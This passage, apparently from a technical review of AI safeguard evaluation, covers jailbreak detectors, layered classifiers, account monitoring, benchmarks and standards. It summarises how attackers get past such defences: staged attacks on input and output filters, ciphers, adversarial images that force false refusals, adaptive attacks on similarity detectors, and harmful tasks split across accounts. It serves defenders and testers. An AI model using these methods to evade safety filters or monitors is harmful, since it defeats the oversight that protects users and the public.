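Narisetty and colleagues used three of these checks on the workspace results, where every rate was 0%. The standard attack had also failed there without Progent, so the zeros could not be evidence for the defence. In one recorded run, the agent read a calendar entry containing the injection, ignored the injection, and answered the user's question about appointments. When asked directly, the agent could carry out three of the six injected tasks. The pipeline had therefore worked, but the agent was unable to do half of the attacker's tasks and did not follow the injections for the other half. Without the workspace results, the mean success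 rate of the standard attack in the other two workplaces was 38.7% with no defence and 6.4% with Progent. The relative reduction is the same as when the workspace is included, but the rate that an operator of such an agent has to plan for is 50% higher.

The check on the judge is especially useful for the most robust models, whose answers rarely include real successes from which to measure the judge's miss rate. A tester can have a version of the model without safeguards answer some of the harmful requests in the same format, then mix those answers in with the answers being judged. If the judge catches 19 of 20 planted successes, the Wilson interval for its miss rate runs from about 1% to 24%. At the same catch rate, it takes around 100 planted successes to narrow the interval to less than ten percentage points.

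## From the detector to the whole system

An attacker who gets a text past a detector still needs the language model behind it to comply, and the model's answer or action has to be good enough to use. The chance of all three is a product:

end-to-end success = P(evades the detector) × P(model complies, given evasion) × P(result is useful, given compliance).

Suppose attackers evade product A's detector 80% of the time, but its model complies with only 10% of what gets through. They evade product B's detector 8% of the time, and its model always complies. If every answer is useful, both products have an end-to-end success rate of 8%. But if the operator of A switches to a more compliant model, A's end-to-end rate could rise to 80% without any change to the detector. A security report therefore needs both the evasion rate, which describes the detector, and the end-to-end rate, which is the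 one to use for estimating harm.

Testers have to measure all three factors on the same attack texts. A text that evades a detector may fail to make the model comply, so multiplying one attack's evasion rate by another attack's compliance rate can overstate the danger.

### The jailbreak tax

Judges usually decide whether an answer looks harmful, not whether it is correct, because few people can check instructions for making a weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers, mainly multiple-choice biology and school mathematics. They got models to refuse these questions, either by instructing or training them to, or by rewording sums about apples as sums about bombs. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

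tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / accuracy without refusals.

The jailbroken accuracy counts only questions that the model answered, so the tax is separate from the success rate. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school mathematics problems. When another model attacked it by repeatedly rewriting the request, the tax was 91%, leaving an accuracy of about 8%. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of answered questions had almost no tax. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax. Two attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku got answers more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

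If evading detectors takes elaborate disguises that confuse the model, the resulting drop in the quality of its answers could be a real benefit of detectors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) tested two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

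Newer models lose much less accuracy. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with thinking set to its maximum, lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from larger size among Llama models. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Most of the 28 jailbreaks were ciphers, which a more capable model can decode, whereas an attack that rewrites the question may lose information that no model can restore.

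For three of the models, Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each jailbreak got past the classifier Anthropic had deployed against biological misuse.

| Attack | Evaded the classifier | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search by Davies and colleagues | 92% to 100% | under 5% |
| Best prompt-injection template | 84% on two of the three models | 10% to 14% |
| Complex ciphers | 52% to 92% | about a third |
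| Most others | close to 0% | varied widely |

Each evasion rate is based on only 25 harmful prompts, so one prompt changes the rate by four percentage points. Even so, the table shows why neither rate is enough alone. Some ciphers evade the classifier nearly as often as the automated search does, but their answers are much worse. Most of the other jailbreaks would be harmless in practice, however well they preserved the model's abilities.

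Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on the tax when they argue that a model is safe. This is sound advice for question answering, where at least one attack avoids the tax almost entirely. There is less evidence on longer tasks, and it points the other way. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. All the questions were harmless, so applying the results to harmful work assumes that jailbreaks affect it in the same way.

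### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A detector's false alarms affect the system's legitimate users. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector flags 95% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

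Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If π is the share of requests that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In a test with 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless items, the same detector would raise 950 correct flags and one false one, so 99.9% of its flags would be correct. Its error rates are the same in use, but harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one. At two minutes per flag, reviewing every flag would take about 336 hours a day, or 42 full-time reviewers, to find 95 malicious requests. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 105,000.

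Small tests can't measure rates this low. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless items, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3% by the rule of three, which would allow 30,000 false alarms a day.

A seller can improve the advertised detection rate by lowering the threshold. The error rates below are invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Malicious requests caught per day | False alarms per day |
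|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 |
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 100,000 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one raises the reported detection rate from 95% to 99% without any change to the detector. At the low threshold, the detector catches four more malicious requests a day and raises 90,000 more false alarms. A buyer who sees only the detection rate can't tell this from an improvement in the detector.

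The average false positive rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that one of their classifiers flagged harmless scientific requests more often than another, although both had the same refusal rate on a general collection of conversations. A biology student may therefore be wrongly flagged far more often than the average user. Testers should measure false positives separately on ordinary traffic and on harmless requests close to the forbidden topic.

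### Attackers who want false alarms

Some attackers may want a detector to block other people's harmless requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (August 2026) studied this for guard models that check images together with text. Their attacker makes tiny changes to ordinary photographs and posts them online. Someone who later uploads one of these photographs with a legitimate request gets a refusal.

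In tests on 100 photographs from each of two standard collections, four guard models flagged almost none of the originals. When the attacker made the larger of the two permitted changes, the guards flagged between 75.6% and 85.9% of the altered photographs, even though the attacker did not know what the users would ask. The attacker could usually choose the reason for the refusal too, for example by making Llama Guard 3 Vision report a violent crime.

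This attacker needed full access to the guard's weights. Photographs altered to trigger one guard triggered the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, so the attack threatens operators of downloadable guards much more than operators of private ones. Compressing or blurring the photographs reduced the attack's success rate against one guard from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already shown that attackers can force false alarms in text filters. An attacker can therefore push a detector's false positive rate far above the rate measured on ordinary traffic. The harm is greater if the operator does more than refuse flagged requests. For example, if repeated flags lead to a ban, someone could get innocent users banned by spreading images that trigger false alarms.

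### When two filters are better than one

Operators often combine filters, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, they miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% together. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, that rises to 5.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second filter adds nothing. Filters trained on similar data tend to miss similar attacks, so 1% is usually too optimistic even in a static test.

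The second filter also adds false positives. If either filter can block a request and each wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, together they flag up to 0.2%. A fair test would compare the pair with a single filter whose threshold is set to give the same false positive rate as the pair.

An attacker who optimizes against both filters undermines the calculation, because they need only one text that passes both. How hard that is depends partly on what the system reveals. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets past the first filter and, independently, one in 1,000 gets past the second. An attacker who guesses at random and sees only the combined verdict needs about a million tries. If the system reveals which filter blocked the text, and the two wordings fit into separate parts of the text, the attacker can work on one filter at a time and needs about 1,000 tries for each, or 2,000 in total.

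McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *STACK* on an open model, Qwen3-14B, with one filter on its inputs and another on its outputs. An existing attack that rewords requests persuasively succeeded on none of a set of clearly dangerous requests. When they attacked the layers in turn, using only verdicts and knowing which layer had blocked each attempt, they succeeded on 71%. They had set the filters to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high. In the example above, it would mean 1.5 million refusals a day. Filters with a realistic threshold would refuse fewer harmless requests, but would probably also have stopped fewer attacks.

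In a second test, they developed the attack on a similar set of filters and transferred it to the target, where it succeeded on 33% of the requests. This figure somewhat overstates how well the attack transfers, because they picked the best candidates by trying them on the target's individual filters.

The filters did make the attack harder. The staged attack worked less well on the unguarded model than the simpler attack, because the extra text needed to pass the filters interfered with the request. The 71% is the result for the best of four candidates, which took 507 hours to develop on a high-end graphics processor. McKenzie and colleagues still recommend layers, but advise operators to make all refusals look alike and take equally long, so that an attacker can't tell which layer blocked a request. They also suggest keeping filters private and different from any public model.

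### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most detailed public record of layering in a commercial system covers Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation with exchanges that were recognisably harmful only when the input and output were read together. A request scattered through a long document looked harmless to the input classifier, and an answer in code words looked harmless to the output classifier.

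They therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the request. This took more compute, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on values that the language model has already computed. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

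In a cascade like this, requests that the probe passes never reach the second classifier, so an attacker only has to fool the probe. If each filter could block a request on its own, the attacker would have to fool both. The designers can make the probe harder to fool by setting its threshold low. This is acceptable because a false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing but does not cause a refusal.

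The table compares the four versions that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. The amount of computation is given relative to the oldest version.

| Version | Computing cost | High-risk flaws found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
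| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier in a cascade | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version takes about a fortieth as much compute to run as the exchange classifier. Its refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it scored without blocking anything. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so the false positive rate can't be much below 0.05%, or about 5,000 refusals in 10 million requests. The 2025 system refused 0.38% of requests.

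In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, the testers found one high-risk flaw, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This is a strong result against skilled people, but the counts are too small to show that the final version is more robust than the oldest one. At the oldest version's rate, the testers would have found an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different models, and the reward scheme changed between tests. The cost saving is much better established than the gain in security.

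The two parts of the final system also seem to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two separate classifiers did. This supports layering different kinds of filters, but the test was static, since nobody had tuned those attacks against the combination. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for the comparison on the same data they used to measure its success.

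Results from outside the reward scheme are less favourable. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers, using substantial effort and automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, although participants in the scheme had found none in 569,000 queries. The automated search by Davies and colleagues also broke the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025, just before the month of traffic on which Anthropic measured the final version's refusals. Layers have evidently increased the effort needed to attack these systems, but one group's many failures did not predict whether another group would succeed.

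### Watching an account over time

All the defences so far judge one request or conversation at a time. An operator can also look for patterns across an account's requests, limit how many it may send, or ban it after repeated flags. These measures work best against attackers who learn from many queries, as in the search by Davies and colleagues, which used 660,000. They also ease the problem of false alarms, because 500 flags on one account in an afternoon are much harder to explain innocently than a single flag.

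A rough calculation shows what limits and bans can add. Suppose an attack needs 600,000 queries. If each account may send 1,000 a day, an attacker with one account needs 600 days. If a third of the queries draw a flag and the operator bans an account after 100 flags, then

accounts needed = 600,000 × 1/3 ÷ 100 = 2,000.

At $5 each, 2,000 accounts would cost $10,000, about 30 times what Davies and colleagues paid for their queries. How much bans help depends heavily on the price of an account. They add little if a service accepts any email address, but may stop the attack completely if it verifies each customer's identity.

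An ordinary user who sends 100 harmless requests a day, of which the detector flags 0.1%, would collect about three false flags a month and be quite safe from such a ban. A scientist who sends as many harmless requests but has 5% of them flagged would collect 150. The ban rule's false positive rate should therefore be measured separately, by counting wrongly banned accounts.

Bans are much less effective against attacks that need few queries. The searches by Nasr and colleagues usually succeeded within 50 queries, too few to reach a limit of 100 flags. The attack that McKenzie and colleagues transferred from a similar set of filters needed 40 queries per request.

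### Detecting similar queries

Operators can try to spot an attack while the attacker is still refining it, because attackers tend to send many slightly different versions of the same item. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a detector for image services that compares each query with the account's earlier ones and cancels the account if the queries are too similar. The paper measured the attacker's burden by the number of fake accounts needed. A similar defence against copying a model could force the attacker to open as many as 65 accounts, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023).

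Attackers can spread their queries over several accounts, which weakens any detector that keeps a separate history for each account. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore compares every query with those from all users and rejects close matches. Opening more accounts does not help an attacker against this defense, and the standard attacks of the time had a success rate of 0% against it.

Those attacks were not adaptive. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested Blacklight and three similar defences against an attacker who learns from rejections how different two queries must be to pass, then makes queries just different enough. Success rates rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets, with a practical number of queries. The defence thus acted as a second detector with yes/no answers, and attackers could search for its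 boundary too.

Harmless users also send similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of still images from a security camera, which a similarity check may wrongly flag as an attack. The same problem would arise for a language model when businesses send the same prompt thousands of times with a different customer's name each time.

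### Harm split into harmless pieces

An attacker can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared three ways of sending the same pieces of two harmful projects to nine models. The attacker completed at least half of the project in 18.7% of runs with all the pieces in one request, 26% with the pieces spread over one conversation, and 37.4% with each piece in a new session. Some models, including GPT-5.4, did not become noticeably easier to exploit when the pieces were separated.

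Checking a whole conversation is not always enough. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that added up a harmfulness score after every turn missed 2,220 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks. Adding up scores can't help if every turn looks harmless. *Magnet* instead lists the components that each user has obtained and raises an alarm when the list covers enough of a known harmful project. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses a single account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that even with a single account, split-up tasks often got past a monitor that examined all of a user's conversations.

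In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who spreads the pieces of an attack over many accounts. One AI agent divided a cybersecurity task among others, and each received what looked like ordinary engineering work. A standard monitor that checked one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack contained in a single conversation but only about 20% of the distributed ones.

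Their own monitor groups similar requests from all accounts and has a language model examine any group that accumulates enough weak signs of misuse. It caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the standard monitor and added almost no delay for 99% of traffic. Testers with full access attacked it for two months, which led to improvements. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

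The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues mixed in 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, whereas the service in the earlier example receives 100,000 harmless requests for each malicious one. Their results are good evidence that combining accounts reveals attacks that a standard monitor misses, but they do not show how many false alarms the method would raise on a large service.

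### Saying which defences were on

Testers often work on accounts that the operator has exempted from bans, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses in a classifier. Davies and colleagues did this, and they state the exemption and add that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. A reader who didn't know about it would underestimate how hard the attack would be on ordinary accounts. Conversely, if bans end every search after 20 queries and the report doesn't mention them, a weak classifier will look strong, even though an attacker with enough accounts could continue the search and get past it.

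Feng and colleagues set a good example by stating that the defences ran unmodified through every stage of their attack and could reject queries or ban accounts. A report on a test of a language-model filter should likewise state whether query-pattern detection, rate limits and bans were active, how many accounts the attacker could use, and what triggered a ban. The best evidence comes from two runs, one with these defences off to measure the detector and one with them on to measure the whole system.

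If only exempt accounts are available, the testers can log the time of every query and every flag, then apply the operator's ban rule to the log. In the earlier example, the log would show 200,000 flags, which means 2,000 banned accounts. This is an estimate for an attacker who ignores bans. An attacker who expected bans might send fewer suspicious queries, practise on another model first, or give up.

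## Existing checklists, benchmarks and standards

Researchers, testing organisations and governments have tried to standardise how people test defences and report the results. Most of these checklists, benchmarks and standards cover AI models or safeguards in general, and cover detectors only as one part of a system.

### The 2019 checklist

In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues broke most of the image defences they examined and asked researchers to make specific, testable claims. A complete claim includes the classifier's accuracy under attack, how much the attacker may change an image, and what the attacker knows. Anyone can then look for an attack within those limits that pushes accuracy below the stated figure.

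A year later, Carlini and colleagues turned such advice into a checklist for people who build defences and for reviewers of their papers. It separates severe flaws, which can invalidate a whole evaluation, from common pitfalls and from problems that affect only a few defences. To avoid the severe flaws, researchers need a precise threat model and adaptive attacks on the complete defence, as earlier sections explained. They should also:

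- release the code and the trained model they tested, with a single command that runs the whole defence on an input;
- report accuracy when nobody is attacking and, if the defence can reject inputs, a ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold (the AUC is the area under it);
- plot attack success against the attacker's budget, and extend the plot until the attack always succeeds;
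- describe every attack they tried, with its settings.

The request for code came from experience in the 2018 study, where Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding other people's defences than attacking them. A company that sells a private detector will rarely publish its weights, but it can give outside testers a fixed version to attack.

The plot of attack success against budget is harder to apply to language models. For images, the budget is the size of the permitted change, and a curve that levels off below 100% reveals a faulty attack. Text has no such natural measure, though testers can count queries, dollars or hours instead. The model behind the filter may also be unable to carry out some goals at any budget, so a curve may level off at 60% even when the attack isn't faulty.

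The checklist has no pass mark. The only minimum it sets for the number of tries is 10,000 per example, for attacks with random noise. It doesn't cover judges, because a tester of image classifiers can compare the output with the correct label. Carlini and colleagues call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could satisfy all of them and one of the strongest defences known at the time did not. They ask readers not to use the list mechanically to decide whether an evaluation is good enough, so a completed checklist on a product page does not establish that the product was evaluated well.

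### A minimum standard for known jailbreaks

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards 1.0 does have a pass mark. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreak techniques reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, whose jailbreak prices appeared earlier, is based on this standard. They argue that any leading developer can meet it with defences that several companies already use and have publicly described.

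The standard covers 67 techniques of four kinds.

| Kind | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request, for example as a gap in a fictional document |
| Augmentation | 21 | Adds pressure or context, such as a persona or a false claim of authority |
| Transformation | 17 | Encodes the text or turns it into another medium |
| Follow-up | 6 | Sends a fixed message after the model's first answer |

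A candidate jailbreak consists of one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public techniques because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts.

A candidate counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, which is 54 of 72. Half of the requests ask for technical information that is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half are less technical but openly harmful. Even a candidate that works on all 36 requests of one kind needs 18 of the other, so it can't pass by exploiting only vague wording or only technical language.

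The standard excludes what Timm and colleagues call dynamic attacks, which use the live target's replies to guide the next attempt. It does allow an attacker to reword a request with a language model that never receives those replies. Timm and colleagues left dynamic attacks out because of their cost and plan to add them in later versions.

Failing the standard is therefore much more informative than meeting it. A single universal jailbreak proves that a model's safeguards have a serious gap. A model that meets the standard may still be vulnerable to a dynamic attack, as Timm and colleagues point out, and even its resistance to static attacks is uncertain. None of the 1,000 random candidates was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of all combinations, or about 300,000 out of 100 million, could still be. All 500 expert-built candidates also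 failed, which makes so high a number less likely but doesn't rule it out.

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication and also offers it to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. The tests use a single message plus scripted follow-ups, so they don't cover AI agents or prompt injections hidden in documents.

### The resilience gap

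A model may give some harmful answers without any jailbreak, and an attack success rate wrongly credits these to the attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, correct for this by testing each request twice. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks for AI systems. The benchmark has 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Maple and colleagues sent each request to eight open-weight models in plain form, and again after disguising it with known jailbreaks. The difference is the resilience gap:

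resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack.

Over all models and categories, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

A system that is unsafe even before an attack can have a small gap, because it has fewer refusals for the attack to remove. These figures are invented.

| | Unsafe answers, plain requests | Unsafe answers, under attack | Resilience gap |
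|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2% | 17% | 15 points |
| System B | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

System B gives far more harmful answers than A in both conditions, but its gap is a third of A's. Dividing the gap by the initial share of safe answers still favors B, since A would lose 15% of its safe answers and B 8%. An operator estimating harm needs the rate of harmful answers under attack.

In the benchmark's results, for example, the rate of unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67% under attack, while the rate for sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The two changes differ by almost 18 percentage points, although the rates under attack are only one point apart.

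Three of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given harmful answers in a form that the automatic judge couldn't read. Maple and colleagues can't tell which. They also warn that a developer could train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. All the benchmark's requests are harmful, so such a model would score well, and the benchmark wouldn't measure how often it rejects harmless requests.

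The benchmark also grades each system on its rate of unsafe answers, not on the gap. Maple and colleagues divide this rate by a reference model's rate. A system with at most half the reference rate is "very good", and one with at least three times the reference rate is "poor". Only "excellent" has an absolute limit, which is 0.1% unsafe answers. The reference is the second-best of only three small models when nobody is attacking, so a different reference could change every grade except "excellent" even if the systems stayed the same.

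The absolute rates are uncertain because the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers in a calibration set. At that error rate, eight perfectly safe models would have appeared to give 37.9% unsafe answers, about twice the 18.65% reported. The judge must have performed quite differently on the benchmark's own answers, where its error rate is unknown. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

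Maple and colleagues intend such benchmarks to support purchasing, release decisions and reports to regulators. Version 1.0 did not cover closed models, agents, long conversations or attacks that adapt to the target. But the same paired method could test a model with and without an outside filter, and they expect guarded systems to do better.

### Official guidance

Guidance from governments deals mostly with the process of testing and leaves pass marks to developers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

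1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand, and what the developer assumes.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access at all and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Collect evidence from expert attacks, tests on existing datasets or automated attacks, and have third parties gather or assess some of it.
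4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* lists access safeguards separately, which helps because readers can't interpret a test without knowing whether account bans were active. It also comes with a template for developers. But tests on existing datasets and expert attacks both count as evidence, and the developer decides how much is enough. A developer could complete all five steps with weak attacks, and only the outside reviewers would probably object.

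The AI Security Institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, works through an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, and the developer bases its release decision partly on that estimate. This gives the developer a reason to measure attackers' success across a range of effort levels, because a single detection rate on a fixed test set can't show how much effort evasion takes.

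The main reference in the United States is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define common terms for attacks and classify them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They find that published results for defences are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. They also want anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it, but acknowledge that many evaluations are weak partly because of the work this takes.

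Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring a defence's different qualities together and plotting them against each other. For a detector, these could be the detection rate under attack and the false positive rate. A detector that catches 95% of attacks with 1% false positives is better than one that catches 90% with the same false positive rate. The choice between the first detector and one that catches 90% with 0.1% false positives depends on how much harmless traffic the operator has, and a single score would hide that tradeoff.

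The taxonomy is voluntary and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk. Vassilev and colleagues think adversarial testing can make attacks too difficult for many attackers. But most defences have no mathematical guarantee, so organisations that rely on AI in high-stakes settings may need protections besides testing. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year. A NIST presentation (2026) lists evaluations by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test how well leading models withstand new attacks on agents.

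The European Union's code of practice has more legal weight. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

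Signatories to the Code of Practice assess a model's most serious risks before release and continue to do so afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists filtering, monitoring and refusal training among the required protections, and Measure 5.1 of the code requires protections that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. Each company defines its own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies can both comply while providing different levels of protection.

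The rule most relevant to detector tests is in Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, the work testers do to bring out everything a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers must use methods that match the capabilities of the people who might misuse the model, for example by adjusting computing power, tools and rate limits. If likely attackers can script 10,000 queries, a test with ten handwritten prompts does not match their capabilities. The rule covers tests of a model's capabilities, but the same reasoning applies to tests of its filters.

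Appendix 3.5 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations by independent outsiders. The encyclopedia article of the same name describes two exemptions, for a model "similarly safe" to one that already complies and for a company that can't find a qualified evaluator. The chapter containing this appendix covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, so a firm that sells only a prompt-injection scanner has no obligations under it.

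### What system cards disclose

Model developers publish many of their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Two cards from 2026, discussed earlier, report on filters differently. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives attack success rates for the model and its injection probes together, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives detection rates for its monitor alone.

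Someone who wants to run Claude as a coding agent can use Anthropic's figures to estimate the risk of a successful injection within 200 attempts, but not how many injections the probes miss. OpenAI reports its monitor's miss rate on known cases, but its figures don't show how often an attacker would obtain usable help.

OpenAI also reports the universal jailbreaks that the UK institute's experts found and the special access those experts had. This is more useful than the monitor's detection rates because it shows that skilled attackers could defeat the complete system, and under what conditions. But a buyer can't use these results to compare the two companies' filters, because the attacks, the goals and the parts of the system tested all differ.

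### Reporting the worst type of attack

Biometrics has a standard that deals with misleading averages. Face and fingerprint readers have to reject photographs, masks and artificial fingers. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing this kind of spoof detection, requires a separate error rate for each type of fake, such as silicone masks or printed photographs:

miss rate for a type = fakes of that type accepted as genuine / fakes of that type presented.

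The summary figure for attacks up to a given difficulty is the highest of these rates, not their average, so adding many easy fakes to the test can't improve it. Testers also report how often the reader rejects genuine users and how often it gives no answer, so a reader can't score better by failing to respond.

The biometric rule would raise the reported miss rate of the scanner in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, described at the beginning, from 27% to 83%. The lower figure covers all attacks, while the higher one comes from the worst of the five groups, in which the scanner missed five of the six attempts to extract the system prompt. The higher figure is the relevant one for an operator whose system prompt is valuable.

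However, the highest of several rates is sensitive to chance. With only six attacks per group, the 95% interval for that 83% runs from 44% to 97%. If a scanner really missed 27% of the attacks in every group, a test of this size would still show a miss rate of 50% or more in at least one of the five groups about two times in three. A report that gives the worst rate therefore needs many more attacks of each type than one that gives only an average.

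In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template jailbreaks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, nearly twice the overall rate, while encodings and small changes to the text did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. These rates are averages over all eight models. Maple and colleagues withhold each model's results by attack category because they can't yet give reliable margins of error, so a buyer can't learn from the benchmark which attack works best against the model they want to buy.

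Reporting by type doesn't make a test adaptive. A laboratory can only build the kinds of fakes it knows about or thinks of, and a new material may fool a reader that rejected all the old ones. This limitation is more serious for text filters, because someone with a language model can try a new style of prompt within minutes, while making a new kind of mask takes materials and skill.

### Comparable or adaptive

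A fixed benchmark runs the same attacks against every system, so a large difference in results probably reflects a difference between the systems. A tailored attack is better evidence of what a determined attacker can do, but its success also depends on the testers. If one team breaks filter A in three hours and another gives up on filter B after ten, B may be stronger or its testers may be less skilled.

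Ranking models fairly can conflict with estimating their security. Some attacks in the MLCommons benchmark search for a prompt that works on a particular model. Maple and colleagues decided not to test any model they had used to build or tune the attacks, because the comparison would be unfair to that model. One such model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was included by mistake, and they warn that its resilience gap may be too high. This would bias a ranking, but the higher gap may be a more accurate estimate of security, since a real attacker would also tune the attack to the target.

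Fixed benchmarks also become less useful with time. Developers can train on published prompts, which is one reason MLCommons keeps its attacks secret. If the organisers replace the attacks to keep up with new ones, they can no longer compare new results with earlier ones. The average gap for text models fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed, so the drop does not show that models became safer.

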